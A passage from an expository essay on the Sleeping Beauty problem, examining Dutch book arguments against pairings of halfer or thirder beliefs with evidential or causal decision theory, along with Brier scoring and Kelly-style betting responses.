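Counting players shows where the $4 comes from. Suppose 400 evidentialists play, 100 for each row. At some point 300 of them see a white room. Of these, 200 gain $18 on the later tickets and 100 lose $24, for an average gain of $4. The same is true of the 300 who see a black room. But the 200 winners belong to both groups, while each of the 200 losers belongs to only one. All 400 players together lose an average of $3 each on these tickets.

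The Dutch book assumes that if Beauty buys a ticket in a white room, that is evidence about what she does in a black room, where her information is different but exactly symmetrical. An evidentialist could deny this, perhaps because a brain scan has shown that separate parts of Beauty's brain make decisions in rooms of different colours. Conitzer replies that the book only has to work in one version of the story, and we can suppose instead that the scan found no influence of room colour. Even without a scan, someone who sees Kim treat a person on her left kindly will expect her to be kind to people on her right.

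The connection between Beauty's choices in the two rooms doesn't have to be perfect either. The present ticket alone costs her $2 on average, and the other room's ticket is worth (2/3) × $9 = $6 to her if she is sure of buying it. So buying looks good whenever it raises her confidence that she buys in the other room by more than 1/3.

She can answer better by comparing herself only with people who know what she knows, as she did with the baseball bets. Among players looking at white walls, buyers average $4 more than decliners. This defence is consistent, but it is harder to accept here than in the baseball game, where the bettor didn't know in advance which announcement she would hear. Here she knows before she wakes that she will make the same purchase in every white or black room, and that these purchases lose money on average.

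Beauty could also restrict EDT to evidence about the outside world, such as what a predictor has done, and ignore evidence about her other choices. Conitzer doubts that anyone can make this distinction coherently. The Dutch book also works without memory loss if two psychological twins share an account, wake in separate rooms, and each treat their own choice as evidence of the other's.

Causal thirders avoid Conitzer's Dutch book, but *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (Korzukhin 2020) constructs one against them in a generalized version of the problem, so all four pairings lose in some version. Korzukhin blames CDT for letting the values of outcomes that the agent knows to be impossible affect her choice, as the value of Suzie's $10 prize does. This Dutch book has to use a non-additive game, because *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows that a causal thirder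 always maximizes her overall expected payout in additive games, which include typical Dutch books. A causal halfer sometimes fails to do so in these games.

### A halfer's case against CDT

Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, accepts Briggs's pairing and uses it to argue for 1/2. According to Zhang, CDT is the wrong theory for this problem, so halfers should follow EDT, and Hitchcock's Dutch book does not threaten them.

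One of Zhang's objections is that causalists normally hold fixed what has already happened, but on Monday, Beauty's Tuesday choice is still in the future. However, the memory loss prevents Monday's choice from influencing Tuesday's, so a causalist can hold Tuesday's choice fixed too.

Zhang also points out that a causal halfer who expects to accept Hitchcock's bet at the other waking foresees an average loss whether she accepts or declines now. Zhang thinks a rational person would suspect a trick and refuse to take part in the experiment. She might well want to leave, but Hitchcock's game doesn't include that option, and she knew all the rules from the start.

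The remaining objection concerns a version with 100 wakings after tails. A causal halfer would accept the bet every time and lose $1,000 on these bets, while an evidential halfer would refuse. But a causal thirder would also refuse, because with 100 tails wakings for each heads waking she would be only 1/101 confident of heads. The larger loss is a stronger reason not to be a causal halfer, but it doesn't show whether to give up causal decision theory or the halfer's belief.

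Zhang's positive argument is the familiar one that Beauty learns nothing by waking, because she knew she would wake up. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) answers it with an outsider, Prince Probability, who meets Beauty while she is awake. She is awake in three of the four combinations of coin and day, and the coin landed heads in only one of those, so he lowers his confidence in heads to 1/3. It is hard to see why he can learn about the coin from her being awake but she cannot.

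Zhang doesn't answer Conitzer's Dutch book, and one of Zhang's other claims makes it difficult to avoid. The claim concerns Technicolor Beauty, the philosopher Michael Titelbaum's variant of the experiment, in which a friend rolls a die to decide whether Beauty will see red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse. The coin and die have four equally likely combinations. If Beauty sees red, she can rule out the one in which the coin landed heads and she sees only blue, so her confidence in heads should be 1/3. The same is true if she sees blue. Briggs objects that an irrelevant piece of paper changes halfers' answer.

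Zhang agrees about the 1/3 but denies that it carries over to the original problem, because Beauty sees both colours after tails, so the two cases overlap. An evidentialist who accepts this has exactly the beliefs that Conitzer's scheme exploits. Sleeping through Tuesday takes the place of the grey room. If the Sunday ticket pays on heads and the waking tickets pay on tails, she buys them all and loses $2.

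### How often to count a bet

Zhang is more persuasive about what thirders can infer from totals. Suppose that someone wins $1 whenever a fair coin lands heads and $2 whenever it lands tails. A third of her winnings come from heads, but the probability of heads is still 1/2. Hitchcock's waking bets have the same structure. Someone who accepts at every waking in effect risks $20 to win $10 on a fair coin, so she loses $5 on average even if 1/2 is the right belief.

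A thirder can reply that Beauty makes her decision at a waking, and that two thirds of wakings follow tails. The thirder and the evidential halfer each count the second tails bet once, the thirder in the probability of tails and the evidential halfer in the payoff. A causal halfer counts it in neither, because each choice wins or loses only one bet. Judging each choice by the total winnings from the whole experiment therefore assumes that the causal halfer is wrong.

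The problem remains even if only one bet is settled per experiment. Suppose that at every waking Beauty is offered a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails, but after tails the bookmaker picks one of her two answers at random and ignores the other. An evidential halfer and a causal thirder both consider this bet fair. A causal halfer values it at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = $2.50, because she gives tails a probability of 1/2 and then halves the loss again for the chance that her current answer is ignored. She would therefore accept worse terms and lose money on average.

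The same choice arises when we score Beauty's beliefs for accuracy instead of counting her money. A common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between a person's confidence in a claim and its truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If Beauty's confidence in heads is h, her score at a waking is (1 − h)² after heads and h² after tails. Adding the scores from all her wakings gives an expected total of 0.5 × (1 − h)² + 0.5 × 2h², which is lowest when h is 1/3. Averaging the scores within each experiment gives an expected score of 0.5 × (1 − h)² + 0.5 × h², which is lowest when h is 1/2. Briggs thinks that causalists should use the total and evidentialists the average. Schwarz likewise suggests that how Beauty should revise her beliefs may depend on whether we use EDT or CDT to assess her method of revision.

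Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, rejects adding up expected winnings for another reason. Beauty bets in sequence, and if she stakes all her money on tails at even odds each time, beginning on Sunday, her expected final wealth is four times her starting wealth, but she loses everything half the time. Abramowitz instead has her maximize the long-run growth rate of her wealth. She should then bet nothing on Sunday and a third of her wealth on tails at each waking, whether we calculate growth per experiment or per waking.

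On this approach, Abramowitz proves that a thirder is immune to Dutch books and a halfer is not. But the proof assumes that the halfer assesses each waking bet on its own, as a causal decision theorist does. If a bet multiplies her wealth by a after heads and by b after tails, this halfer accepts when a × b is above 1, while a thirder accepts when a × b² is above 1. A halfer who follows evidential decision theory expects to bet twice after tails, so she squares b and accepts the same bets as the thirder.
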